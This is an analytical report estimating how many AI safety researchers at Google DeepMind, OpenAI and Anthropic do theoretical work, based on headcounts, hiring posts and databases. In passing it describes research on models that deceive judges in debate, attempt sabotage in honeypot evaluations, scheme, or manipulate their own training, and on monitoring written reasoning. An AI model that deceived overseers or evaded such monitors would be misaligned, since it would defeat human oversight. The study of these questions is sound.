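None of the 41 people named under theory appears in Arb Research's lists of staff at the frontier labs. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Hilton had both worked at such labs, but by 2025 Irving was at the AI Security Institute and Hilton at ARC. Taken literally, the section implies that none of the labs' safety staff work on theory.

Zero is too low for two reasons. The lists for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain only "some names", 69 in all, so they leave out most of the staff. Also, some of the papers and posts listed under theory have authors at a lab. Marcus Hutter, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, co-wrote two of them, and his colleague Alex Turner contributed to a third under his forum name. Hutter isn't among the 29 people Arb Research lists at the company.

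The larger problem is that Arb Research files most of the labs' theoretical work under other agendas. One example is prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Irving published in 2025. In earlier versions of debate, AI systems could break a hard question into easier ones, and a dishonest system could exploit this by constructing an argument whose flaw was too hard to find. In the new protocol, one system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The result counts as formal work on any reasonable definition, because it is a theorem that an honest debater can win, under certain stability assumptions, with about as much computation as its opponent.

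Arb Research lists the paper under debate, in the section "Make AI solve it", and again under black-box methods that use existing models to align later ones. Debate has the approach tag "engineering / cognitive", so a search for mathematics and philosophy would miss the paper too. Neither entry has an FTE estimate, so the time spent on the paper's proof isn't counted in any total taken from the review.

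The review's classification also separates Irving and Brown-Cohen, who wrote the proof together. Arb Research lists Irving under asymptotic guarantees as well as debate, so he counts as a theorist. It lists Brown-Cohen only under debate, although he is one of just six staff named on the review's *Google Deepmind* page. A count of the names under "Theory" would therefore include Irving, who works outside the lab, but not his co-author at Google DeepMind.

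Misfiling one person has a large effect because so few people are involved. McAleese put Google DeepMind's safety staff at 30. If Brown-Cohen spent all his time on proofs, moving him from debate to theory would raise the company's theory share from zero to 3%. Also moving Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist at the company whom Arb Research lists under debate, would raise it to 7%.

Conceptual work is even more scattered. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda and his colleagues argue for a change of research strategy, is listed under interpretability. The multi-agent category includes papers by Joel Leibo and Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind on aligning AI systems with social norms and keeping large groups of agents safe. Arb Research tags writing model specifications as engineering, but one of the two people named there is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is also on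 the Anthropic list. The plan by Shah and his colleagues is in Google DeepMind's own entry, and the lab entries have no FTE estimates.

The review misses some conceptual work because it used only public information, mainly papers and blog posts, and left out privately circulated documents. The reviewers say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the sort that can become a paper. Experiments usually produce something publishable, but a threat model written for a lab's managers may never leave the company. The review is therefore good evidence that the labs employ few people on agendas like natural abstractions or tiling agents, but weak evidence of how much theory their staff do in total.

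### Safety staff as a share of all staff

Arb Research also gives an upper limit on the safety team's share of all staff at each of five companies. Judging by the other rows of the table, the figures belong to the companies as follows.

| Company | Safety team as a share of all staff |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% |
| OpenAI | under 3% |
| Meta | under 2% |
| xAI | under 1% |

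The company at under 5% is Anthropic, because its leaders put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, which is Dario Amodei's figure. One of the two at under 3% is OpenAI, which has announced a goal of fully automating AI research by March 2028. Meta is the only one of the five that didn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The other company at under 3% is therefore Google DeepMind, and confusing it with OpenAI wouldn't change the limit for either.

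These are ceilings, so they don't show whether Anthropic's true figure is 4.9% or 2%. As a rough check, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column. That average fits Arb Research's limits only if Anthropic employed more than about a fifth of the combined staff. That is possible, but it would also require the three largest companies to be close to their ceilings.

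Olson's total includes about 200 people at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15. Mentat complains that nobody has defined what the figure measures. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Olson included teams working on misuse and product safety. One full-time theorist would be 7% of OpenAI's safety staff by McAleese's count but only 0.5% by Olson's.

### Errors and changes between years

Soon after the 2025 review appeared, a reader from AE Studio reported that the entry on the company's alignment research listed three papers under nonexistent titles, though the links led to real papers. The entry also cited a critique that seemed to be invented, with a placeholder instead of a web address. The reader suspected that a language model had made the errors and wondered how many other entries had the same problem. Arb Research has since corrected the titles and removed the critique.

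The reviewers had used language models for narrow tasks, including formatting, and watched the results closely. When another reader asked about AI assistance, a co-author replied that Arb Research's team had written the review entirely themselves. The review still has some mistakes in its author names. The entry on synthetic data credits *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* to Haotian Jiang and colleagues, while another entry correctly credits Jiaxin Wen and colleagues. A paper on inoculation prompting (asking a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards) also has different lead authors in different entries. These mistakes don't change any FTE estimate, but anyone who uses the review's author names to work out who employs the field's researchers should check them against the papers.

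Comparing years is harder still because the reviewers changed their categories in 2025. They replaced their main division, between controlling AI systems and understanding them, with one between black-box methods, which work with a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which examine its internals. They also defined agendas less by their leaders and more by the type of solution, and added sections for the labs and for multi-agent work. They call the resulting taxonomy "specific to this year". Such changes can distort trends. For example, Byrnes's research moved from "Control the thing" in 2024 to "Safety by construction" in 2025, although he was still pursuing the same programme.

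The search changed too. The reviews contained about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to about 360, so most of the 2025 increase must come from a more thorough search. Leech also assigned each piece of work to a single cluster, whereas the 2025 reviewers allowed several. This raises the totals for subjects with many overlapping entries, such as interpretability, but mostly not for theory. Theory's share of the listings could therefore have fallen between 2023 and 2025 even if nobody had changed jobs. Finding out whether it really fell would require sorting all three years' entries again under one set of headings. For 2025, Arb Research has published the code and all 3,300 candidate links needed to do this.

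## What the labs say about their own teams

Researchers at a lab know far better than outsiders how their colleagues spend their time. But they mostly write about their teams to recruit people or explain a plan, and they don't need to count theorists for either. Instead they publish total headcounts, lists of research areas and announcements of new priorities. Press reports add a few numbers, usually from former employees.

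### The size of Google DeepMind's team

Most of Google DeepMind's work on existential risk from AI happens in its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. In August 2024 the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how big the team now was, Rohin Shah, who leads it, said that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. He had calculated the growth rates using one arbitrary boundary and expected any other boundary to give similar rates.

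Together, the two growth rates come to 90%. At that rate, a team of 30 to 50 people in August 2024 would have had about 16 to 26 at the start of 2023, which fits McAleese's estimate of 20 for 2022. McAleese's estimate of 30 for 2025 is at the bottom of Shah's range for 2024, so it is probably too low unless the team stopped growing.

Shah's range leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products or on adversarial robustness, which means making models hard to trick. Gemini Safety, the group that trains safe behaviour into Google's Gemini models, was a separate team in the same department. The division between the two teams was unclear, since several projects on Shah's team also aimed at safety methods that could be tried immediately. The excluded groups probably had few theorists. If so, theorists made up a larger share of Shah's team than of the company's technical safety staff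 as a whole.

These figures give the denominator of the theory share but not the numerator. Growth alone can lower that share. If the team had 20 people at the start of 2023 and three were theorists, theorists made up 15% of it. With the reported growth and the same three theorists, their share would have fallen to 8% by August 2024.

Even insiders may not have better numbers. In the comments under a 2025 Google DeepMind hiring post, someone replied that the company did more capability research than AGI safety research, but that they didn't know the ratio and it was hard to find out. The split between theory and experiments within safety research would be even harder to find out, because it doesn't follow team boundaries.

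### Google DeepMind's change of course

Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of the team's leaders, give the plainest statement about the balance between conceptual and practical work. They write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team historically worked on "more conceptual alignment approaches", which it hoped would still work for AI far more capable than people. It avoided current priorities for Gemini because that work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

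The team has since changed its approach and now has a research area called Deep Alignment. Its members choose projects likely to carry over to future systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar think the models that will greatly speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to today's for progress on alignment to transfer. They also want to be ready in case a near-future Gemini model starts doing that research itself.

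This contrasts sharply with 2024, when a reader suggested that the team should mainly work on practical safety methods it could test on existing models. Someone on the team disagreed, guessing that working only on such methods would slow its research progress about tenfold, and said they shouldn't be the team's main work "at least while models are still not that capable". Models are now much more capable, so the change of course is roughly what that person implied would happen.

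This is good evidence that the balance moved away from conceptual work between 2024 and 2026, but poor evidence of how much of the work was conceptual at the start. "More conceptual" gives no number, and Shah and Farquhar use the phrase in their account of Deep Alignment, so it may describe only the team's earlier alignment research and not its interpretability work or its tests for dangerous capabilities. In August 2024 the team named amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability as its big bets. Interpretability at the time mostly meant the experimental work of training sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler parts.

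A "conceptual approach" can also consist largely of experiments. A researcher may conclude by argument that future AI systems will be able to fool human judges, then spend two years testing debate as a remedy. Those two years count as empirical work under the definitions used here.

### Seven research areas

The July 2026 summary allows a rough estimate of the share itself, because Shah and Farquhar sort the team's research into seven areas:

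- agent control and monitorability
- deep alignment
- language model interpretability
- amplified oversight
- alignment evaluations
- frontier safety
- causal alignment

Of the team's seven areas, only causal alignment is largely theoretical. Its researchers study what one can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals by experimenting on it. Their main recent result is a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. If the areas were all the same size and nobody did theory in the other six, theory would take up one seventh of the team's effort, or 14%.

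Amplified oversight also includes some theory, notably prover-estimator debate. Shah and Farquhar write that most of the effort here goes into experiments on debate, so at most half of it can be theory. Adding half of this area's one-seventh share brings the total to 21%. The debate experiments are still unpublished, so the area looks more theoretical from its published papers than it is.

Neither percentage is a firm limit. Causal alignment researchers have also been developing ways to measure how goal-directed language models are, which is empirical work and would lower the 14%. Other areas include some theory, which would raise it. For example, monitorability researchers rely on the argument that a model has to write out its reasoning to succeed at a hard task, so a monitor can read it. They have formalised a measure of how far this argument still holds for a new model design, called opaque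 serial depth. They have also worked out a framework for when a developer can train on a model's written reasoning without making it less readable.

Some conceptual work doesn't fit any of the seven areas. Shah and Farquhar list "technical planning" among the team's highlights, which includes the long plan for AGI safety that Shah and his colleagues published in 2025. The Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks from its models, is also hard to classify. Defining which capabilities are dangerous enough to require protective measures is conceptual work, but it is also company policy, so a strict count of technical research might exclude it.

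The assumption that the areas are equal in size is even weaker. Shah and Farquhar give no staff numbers for any of them. They chose the headings to organise a summary, which tells readers as much about a two-person project as about a team of twelve. In Google DeepMind's 2025 hiring post, Shah said that he generally doesn't assign people to topics. They choose their own if they can convince him the project could plausibly help and can find enough collaborators, so there is no reason to expect the areas to end up the same size. Frontier safety is a partial exception because managers assign more of the tasks there, but that work has spread across so many Google teams that its size depends on who is counted.

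Some evidence suggests that causal alignment is one of the smaller areas. In 2024 much of the work involved outside collaborators, whose time doesn't count as lab FTEs. Google DeepMind's August 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, describes sub-teams for improving the alignment of future Gemini models, simulating future risks, interpretability, control, debate and monitorability, alignment assessment, and tools for safety research. None is for causal or theoretical work. The advert is for engineers, though, so there was little reason to mention a group that mostly proves theorems. It doesn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework either.

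The estimate changes a lot with the assumptions. For a team of 42 people, which is within Shah's range for 2024:

| Assumption | Theory FTEs | Theory share |
|---|---|---|
| Two people on causal alignment and no theory elsewhere | 2 | 5% |
| Six people in each area, with theory only in causal alignment | 6 | 14% |
| The same, plus half of amplified oversight | 9 | 21% |
| The same, plus a tenth of the other five areas | 12 | 29% |

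The range of 5% to 29% is wide, but it makes the zero implied by McAleese's categories very unlikely. Theorists could be a majority only if the facts about the team were quite different. The calculation covers only the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, not Google's product safety staff.

### What Google DeepMind's hiring posts add

Hiring posts describe the people a lab wants next, which is what matters for judging whether the lab will fill a gap by itself. They are a less direct guide to the people it already has. A team might advertise only for engineers because it already has plenty of theorists, or because it has none and doesn't value theory.

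When the company was still called DeepMind, it advertised for two safety teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, which later grew into the present one. The advert said the Alignment Team worked on how to avoid cases in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. A researcher could work on that problem with proofs, arguments or experiments. The August 2026 advert instead names methods and products, such as control systems for Google's own AI agents. This difference fits the change of course that Shah and Farquhar describe, but the comparison is imperfect because the earlier advert was for scientists and engineers and the later one was only for engineers.

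In the 2025 post, Shah was looking for research scientists and research engineers. The first hires would be mostly engineers, and later ones would be more evenly split. Research scientists at a lab usually run experiments too, so a more even split doesn't mean half of the later hires would be theorists. If a team of 40 with six theorists hires ten engineers, the theorists' share falls from 15% to 12%.

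The post also listed six things Shah hoped the team would achieve by the end of 2025. One was purely conceptual, a published roadmap for AGI safety, and none was a theorem. Two combined practical work with a sketch of a safety case. The other three were a study of how models reason in writing, a demonstration that debate beats strong alternatives on a realistic task, and safety measures based on models' internals. Shah expected to achieve four or five of the six.

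He used to think that the team should work on whatever projects seemed most important. By 2025 he wanted it to concentrate on research that Google DeepMind would eventually use, or that needed a lab's advantages, such as huge amounts of computing power, access to the best models or confidential knowledge. When someone on the team wanted to do other important work, he was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration or mentoring. About ten team members did a lot of mentoring, and over a year they supervised around 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

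Most mathematical work needs none of those advantages, so Shah's policy favours doing theory outside the lab. He allowed exceptions such as debate, which he counted among the incremental projects he wanted the team to pursue. The theory behind debate was also clearly connected to planned experiments.

Conceptual skill still mattered in hiring. Shah wrote that interviewers would look for people who could reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet. A candidate might have to discuss whether an AI assistant that learned how its own training worked would try to manipulate it, a question with no agreed answer. This suggests that many of the team's experimenters could do conceptual work part-time, though passing such an interview doesn't make someone a theorist.

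By 2026, practical skill had become more prominent in hiring posts. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, require researchers to be fairly skilled engineers but mostly care how productive a candidate is with AI coding agents. That would exclude a mathematician who doesn't program, but perhaps not one who can direct an agent well. In a separate post, Google DeepMind sought people for a new applied interpretability team, ideally with experience in machine learning engineering.

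Farquhar and Shah also expect a growing fraction of the team's effort to go into putting its research into practice, mainly through deep alignment and control. Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that this takes so much work partly because Google has to produce a single set of model weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect any of the others.

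If implementation rose from 20% to 40% of the team's effort and everything else shrank in proportion, a theory share of 14% would fall to about 10%. But the two researchers also plan to keep working on aligning very powerful systems, including amplified oversight. The extra effort could instead come from older experimental projects, which would leave the theory share unchanged.

### OpenAI

For OpenAI there are several headcounts and almost nothing on what kind of work the people did.

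OpenAI's best-known theorist before 2021 was Paul Christiano, who left that year to found ARC. In 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, published the original proposal for debate, which included a mathematical result about how hard a question the method could settle. So at least two OpenAI researchers, Christiano and Irving, did some formal work at the time. Both also ran experiments, so their combined time on theory may have been less than two FTEs.

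The total can't have been much larger. Todd's figure for the whole field was about 30 people in 2017, and the Vox figure for 2020 was about 50, so even a dozen theorists at OpenAI would have been about a quarter of the field in 2020. No large group of theorists followed Christiano to ARC, which had only two people in McAleese's count for 2022. "A handful" fairly describes OpenAI's theorists before 2021, but a more precise estimate isn't possible.

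The later figures describe groups of different scope.

| Date | People | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | about 7 | Scalable alignment team |
| Mid-2023 | about 20 | Superalignment team |
| Before the departures of 2024 | about 30 | All staff working on AGI safety |
| August 2024 | about 16 | All staff working on AGI safety |
| 2025 | 15 | Technical safety researchers, as estimated by McAleese |

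OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The figure of about 20 members comes from Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The team replaced an earlier, smaller effort, so the rise from 7 to 20 may be partly due to a change in whom the team included.

The figures of 30 and 16 come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported them in Fortune that August. Kokotajlo knew the people concerned and still had friends among them, but he had been gone for four months and had become a critic of the company. In the remarks Goldman quotes, OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company's safety record but didn't offer a different number. Kokotajlo counted people working on issues related to AGI safety, which may include governance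 researchers like himself. Goldman notes that other employees worked on the safety of current models.

Later reports made the estimate sound more dramatic. A fall from 30 to 16 is a loss of 47%, which Goldman's headline gave as "nearly half". In October, Fortune (2024) wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, but that phrase could easily include product safety staff. Obsolete's *End of an Era*, also from October, cites Fortune's August report for a loss of more than half. Both of Kokotajlo's numbers are approximate. The loss would be 39% if the true figures were 28 and 17, and 53% if they were 32 and 15.

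Meanwhile, OpenAI grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to 1,700 by October 2024, according to Obsolete. By Kokotajlo's figures, AGI safety staff therefore fell from about 4% of employees to under 1%. This drop is much clearer than anything these numbers can show about theoretical work.

The effect of the departures on the share of theorists depends on who left. If the original 30 included two theorists, for example, their share would have risen from 7% to 13% had both stayed and fallen to zero had both left. Goldman names ten people who left, including Leike and Sutskever, but doesn't describe their work. Five of the ten co-wrote a well-known 2023 experimental paper on whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Many of those who left were clearly experimenters, so the share of theorists may well have risen even as safety research shrank.

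Staff can stay at a lab after their team closes. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, some of the remaining members moved to teams where they could do similar work, according to Kokotajlo. In October the company disbanded its AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, and moved its staff to other teams. That team did policy and economic research, so a count of technical safety staff would leave most of it out.

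Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what could be published. He is the only source for this in Goldman's report. If he is right, outsiders would miss conceptual work more often than experiments, because conceptual work includes threat models, which describe how the company's product could do harm.

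By the end of 2025, the OpenAI safety teams that Arb Research listed included alignment, interpretability, robustness and preparedness, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. None of the listed teams had "theory" in its name. Olson more recently counted about 200 full-time safety staff, but that number probably includes product safety, so we can't tell from it whether AGI safety research recovered or how much of it was theoretical.

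### Anthropic

Anthropic probably has the largest group of AGI safety researchers of the three labs. In a footnote to the 2025 hiring post, Shah wrote that Anthropic's safety team was likely substantially larger than his own at Google DeepMind, and that OpenAI's had probably been about as large as his before people started to leave. His guess about OpenAI fits Kokotajlo's figure of 30. McAleese also estimated that Anthropic had more people than Google DeepMind, 40 compared with 30.

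Shah was defending his team's productivity at the time. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had produced similar numbers of AGI safety papers in 2023 and 2024, so a higher estimate of Anthropic's team size made Google DeepMind's team look more productive per person. That gave him a motive to guess high, although he called the comparison "very dumb" and pointed out that it ignored unpublished work.

Arb Research's list of Anthropic's safety teams includes interpretability, alignment evaluations, stress-testing, and work on the character of its model Claude. As at OpenAI, no listed team is specifically for theory, so the best evidence of conceptual work comes from a few well-known individuals. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Arb Research lists under model specifications, wrote long reports on whether AI systems would seek power or deceive their developers. Amanda Askell, also a philosopher by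 training, leads the work on Claude's character.

The two philosophers, Carlsmith and Askell, would be 5% of McAleese's 40, but this isn't an estimate of the share of staff who do conceptual or formal work, because counting philosophers measures people's education better than their work. Anthropic surely has other staff who write threat models and research plans without being known for it, and both philosophers are hard to classify. Carlsmith wrote his best-known report on power-seeking before he joined the company. Askell's work produces both a description of how Claude should behave, which is conceptual, and a model trained to behave that way, which is empirical.

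The figures drawn so far from Anthropic's October 2026 *S-1*, the prospectus for its share offering, don't improve the estimates. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee, calculated from revenue over twelve months and the latest annual headcount. Dividing Anthropic's revenue by that figure would give a total for all staff, including accountants and salespeople. Applying Arb Research's ceiling of 5% to that total would give a maximum number of safety staff, but not how many of them do theory.

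*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from a close reading of the filing, and none is a staff number. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter in the filing and plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and he thinks it wants to sound like a normal company. A prospectus written in that spirit would be a poor guide to how much conceptual research Anthropic does, because investors have little reason to care about such research.

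Farquhar and Shah's 2026 hiring post contains the only direct comparison of the three labs. They believe their team's work at Google DeepMind tends to be "driven more by conceptual arguments" about future AI than that of the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. They explain that much of the research on current systems probably won't carry over to systems that pose serious risks. If they are right, and if the difference extends to how people spend their time, safety staff at Anthropic and OpenAI spend a smaller share of their time on theory than those at Google DeepMind.

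Both conditions are doubtful. Farquhar and Shah present the comparison as their own perception, in a post meant to attract people who like their approach. They have some basis for it, since many former members of their team now work at the other two labs. But their examples of conceptually driven work are debate, a training method that removes the incentive for certain kinds of cheating, and honeypot evaluations, which test whether a model will attempt sabotage when given a realistic opportunity. Researchers choose such projects by arguing about future systems but carry out most of them as experiments, so a lab could do more conceptually driven work than the other two without employing more theorists.

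## Lists of named people: team pages, author lists and databases

Other people can check a list of names in a way they can't check a total. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 safety researchers in 2025, and a sceptic can only answer with a different number. With 30 names, the sceptic could look up each person's papers and see who proves theorems and who trains models. A complete list for the three main labs would nearly settle what share of their safety staff does conceptual or formal work, but nobody has published one. The existing lists are partial, and most of their compilers had other purposes.

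### From names to a count

A compiler first collects names from public sources, usually team pages, papers the lab has tagged as safety research, forum posts, the credits in technical reports on new models, and LinkedIn. The choice of source affects who is included. A team page may list an engineer who has never published, as well as the office manager. The credits for a large model can include hundreds of people, few of whom work on safety.

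The compiler then merges duplicates. The instructions for contributors to AI Watch, a public database of people who work on AI safety, give the example of "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray". People also change their names. Next, the compiler needs to record each person's employer and, if the count is for a particular year, the dates they joined and left. Team pages rarely give dates, so AI Watch contributors look up old copies in the Internet Archive.

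Sorting people by type of work is the last and hardest step. Job titles help little. A 2026 hiring post from Google DeepMind's safety team describes the job as "member of technical staff", although some hires will be more like engineers and others more like scientists. On LinkedIn, a mathematician and someone who builds tests could have the same title, so the compiler has to read what each person has written and guess about anyone who has published nothing.

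### AI Watch

Issa Rice began AI Watch in October 2017 with funding from Vipul Naik. It was still active in early 2026. *AI Watch and Org Watch*, its entry in the ecosyste.ms index of software projects, lists the latest change as 30 January.

Rice says on AI Watch's "About" page that the database has no firm criteria for inclusion. Rice generally looks for original public work on AI safety, which could be a paper, blog post, Facebook post or substantial comment on someone else's post. Rice also considers people whose names come up often in online discussions. The database includes office managers at safety organisations but not funders.

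Rice treats companies that are trying to build AGI differently, and tries to add only their safety staff, but adds everyone if it isn't possible to tell who those are. One lab's entry could therefore list only safety researchers while another's lists every employee Rice could find. The difference between their totals would then reflect what the labs' websites show more than the labs' priorities.

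Each row in the database describes a position, with labels that contributors choose from fixed lists. A copy of the code on uithub shows the full set. One label records whether the job itself concerns safety, or whether the employer is an AGI company that has voiced safety concerns and an outsider can't be sure what the job involves. Another gives the subject of the work, with nine options including technical research, software engineering, policy and strategy.

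None of the nine subject labels separates theory from experiments, and some would make the share harder to calculate. A contributor could file someone who writes threat models under technical research or strategy. An engineer who runs safety experiments all day might be listed under software engineering and so be left out of a count of technical researchers. Most positions also have no subject label yet, according to a note in the site's code.

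The database also has a table that lists people by research agenda, which could have been used to separate those working on agent foundations from those working on more experimental subjects. But the documents filed under two of the agendas, reward modelling and iterated amplification, all date from 2018 or 2019, so the table is probably long out of date.

Each row is a position, so one person can have several rows. Andrew Critch has two for the start-up Encultured AI, as part-time chief executive from December 2021 and full-time chief executive from March 2022. Neither has an end date. Including the row for his co-founder, Nick Hay, two people account for three positions with no end date.

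Contributors have a query that flags anyone with more than one open position at the same organisation, so Critch's case is easy to find. The other published checks for duplicates also work within a single organisation, so they would miss a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and still had an open position at OpenAI. Counting each name once across all labs would correct the total, but the compiler would still need to find out where the researcher works now.

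### The 80,000 Hours estimates

In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Hilton reached the 80,000 Hours figure of 300 people by guessing what proportion of each organisation's employees listed in AI Watch worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. The guess matters most for the labs, where AI Watch may have listed every employee. If the database has 300 names for a lab, raising the guess from 5% to 10% raises the count from 15 people to 30.

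Hilton left out people still training for a safety career and people who, like himself, wrote about the problem without working on it directly. About two thirds of the 300 did technical research. He thought the total could be too low if AI Watch was missing people, or too high if it listed some twice or kept them after they had left the field. His 90% interval of 100 to 1,500 extends much further above the estimate than below it, so he was evidently more worried about missing people than about duplicates.

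That first estimate took him three or four hours. In December 2022 he spent about two days on a better one, which he described in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*. This time he used three sources and adjusted each to fit his own definitions.

| Source | Technical safety FTEs (mean) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech | 580 | 125–1,848 |
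| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 | 110–552 |

Leech's figure is about three times AI Watch's, probably because he included a proportion of all academic computer scientists. Many of those academics would never appear in a database of people known for AI safety.

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three figures, 312, which accounts for the "three quarters of 400" in his published total. McAleese's count of 277 is close to 312, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because that count was one of the three figures Hilton averaged. Leaving it out gives 337, so the circularity has little effect.

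The new interval for the whole field was narrower than the old one, but that is little reason to trust it more. Averaging several estimates reduces error only if their errors are independent, and the same person decided what counted as safety work in all three cases.

Hilton also used AI Watch to compare the number of researchers with the number of all staff at organisations with enough data, which is closer to the kind of ratio needed for a theory share. From this he estimated how many people worldwide worked in supporting roles, with a mean of 770 and a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. A theory share from the same data would be even less certain, because theorists and experimenters are harder to tell apart by job title than researchers and support staff.

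### Double counting and borrowed names

The best-documented case of double counting is in McAleese's 2022 post. Its first version had a row for the Alignment Forum, apparently of 50 people, alongside those for organisations. A commenter checked who wrote that year's top posts and found Paul Christiano of ARC, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and someone from Conjecture, all of whom McAleese had already counted under their employers. The commenter estimated that four or five of the top eight authors had been counted twice.

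McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in about the previous six months and replaced the row with 80 people he called "Other". The row grew even though he had removed the duplicates, because his first figure had missed many people who belonged in it.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of posts per author, which implied that about 70% of authors had posted only once in six months. These authors probably included both full-time researchers who seldom write for the forum and students trying out an idea, and a count of names gives both the same weight.

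University centres cause a similar problem because their websites list students, as CHAI's does, and affiliates they don't employ. The staff page of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, includes Allan Dafoe and Joslyn Barnhart as affiliates, although both work at Google DeepMind. Arb Research also names Dafoe among Google DeepMind's staff, so anyone who merged the two lists without checking for duplicates would count him twice. A strict count of technical staff would exclude him, because he works on governance and strategy.

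Another commenter on McAleese's 2022 post found that two of the non-technical organisations had no full-time researchers, though McAleese had counted 15 across the two. A Cambridge centre listed many advisers and affiliates but only about three research staff. The commenter's corrections, which included some additions, would have lowered the non-technical total from 93 to about 55. McAleese accepted some of them and settled on 86.

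Author lists include people from outside a lab. For example, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research is the lead author of one of the OpenAI papers in Arb Research's review, on training models not to scheme. The effect could be large at Google DeepMind, where Shah's team mentored about 50 outside researchers in a year. Counting them as staff would make the team look about twice its real size.

Interns are also hard to count. Rice found that most organisations leave them off their team pages, but they do appear as authors on papers. An intern who spends three months at a lab contributes a quarter of an FTE that year, and readers can't tell this from the paper.

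Lists drawn from model reports have the worst scope problem. LLMpeople's *OpenAI*, a page on a site that compiles researchers from such reports, names 324 researchers of every kind, including Amanda Askell, who has since moved to Anthropic. A list like this could include most of OpenAI's safety staff, but a reader couldn't tell from it how many there were.

### Checking the estimates against the labs

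Google DeepMind is the only lab that has given a usable figure for the size of its safety team, so that figure is the best check on outside estimates. For OpenAI, the nearest substitute is a count of the safety staff named in public.

Arb Research's partial list for 2025 has 17 people at OpenAI. It omits Bowen Baker and Melody Guan, who were lead authors on two of the company's listed safety papers. Adding them brings the total to 19. One of the 19 is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon who sits on OpenAI's board, so 18 is a safer minimum.

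| Lab | McAleese's estimate | Figure for comparison | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2022 | 20 | 16–26 at the start of 2023, worked out from the team's growth rates | 23% too low to 25% too high |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 30 | 30–50 in August 2024 | 0–40% too low |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 15 | at least 18 named people | at least 17% too low, if all 18 qualify |

McAleese's 2022 estimate for Google DeepMind was fairly accurate, but his 2025 estimate is probably too low. If the team grew by another 37% in the year after August 2024, it had 41 to 69 people, and he missed 27% to 56% of them. He had counted authors in 2022 but relied more on intuition in 2025. This suggests that counting names works better, but one lab is too little evidence to show it.

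The OpenAI comparison is weaker. Arb Research's list covers teams such as Model Policy, and McAleese may have left their members out on purpose. If four of the 18 did policy or product work, his figure of 15 would cover the other 14. But the list is incomplete, so the number of technical safety researchers was probably higher than 15.

Both 2025 estimates therefore seem too low, perhaps by a quarter or a third. There is no comparable test for Anthropic. Arb Research names 23 people there, which is consistent with McAleese's estimate of 40 but doesn't show that it is right.

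### Are theorists easier to find?

An undercount of a third matters a lot for the number of theorists but may not matter for their share. Suppose that, on average, a list includes each theorist $r_T$ times and each experimenter $r_E$ times. Someone missing from the list counts as 0 and someone listed twice counts as 2. If the true theory share is $s$ and the share in the list is $s'$, then

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{r_T}{r_E} \times \frac{s}{1-s}$$

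The rates at which a list includes theorists and experimenters affect the estimated share of theorists only through their ratio. A list that omits half of each group, or counts everyone twice, still gives the right share. But if theorists are twice as likely to appear as experimenters, a true share of 10% shows up as 18%, and if they are half as likely, it shows up as 5%.

Several of the sources are biased towards theorists. Rice looks for original public writing, and someone whose job is to develop arguments produces more of it than someone who maintains a training system. Forum posts have the same bias. Papers do too, if the compiler takes names from citations. Arb Research's review lists every author when a paper has three or fewer, but only the first author when it has more. The proof on prover-estimator debate therefore contributes both its authors' names, while an experimental paper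 with ten authors contributes one.

These lists can also have the opposite bias and omit people who do conceptual work inside a lab, because their plans and threat models may never become public. The lists can omit engineers too, but engineers are more likely to appear in the long author list of a model report.

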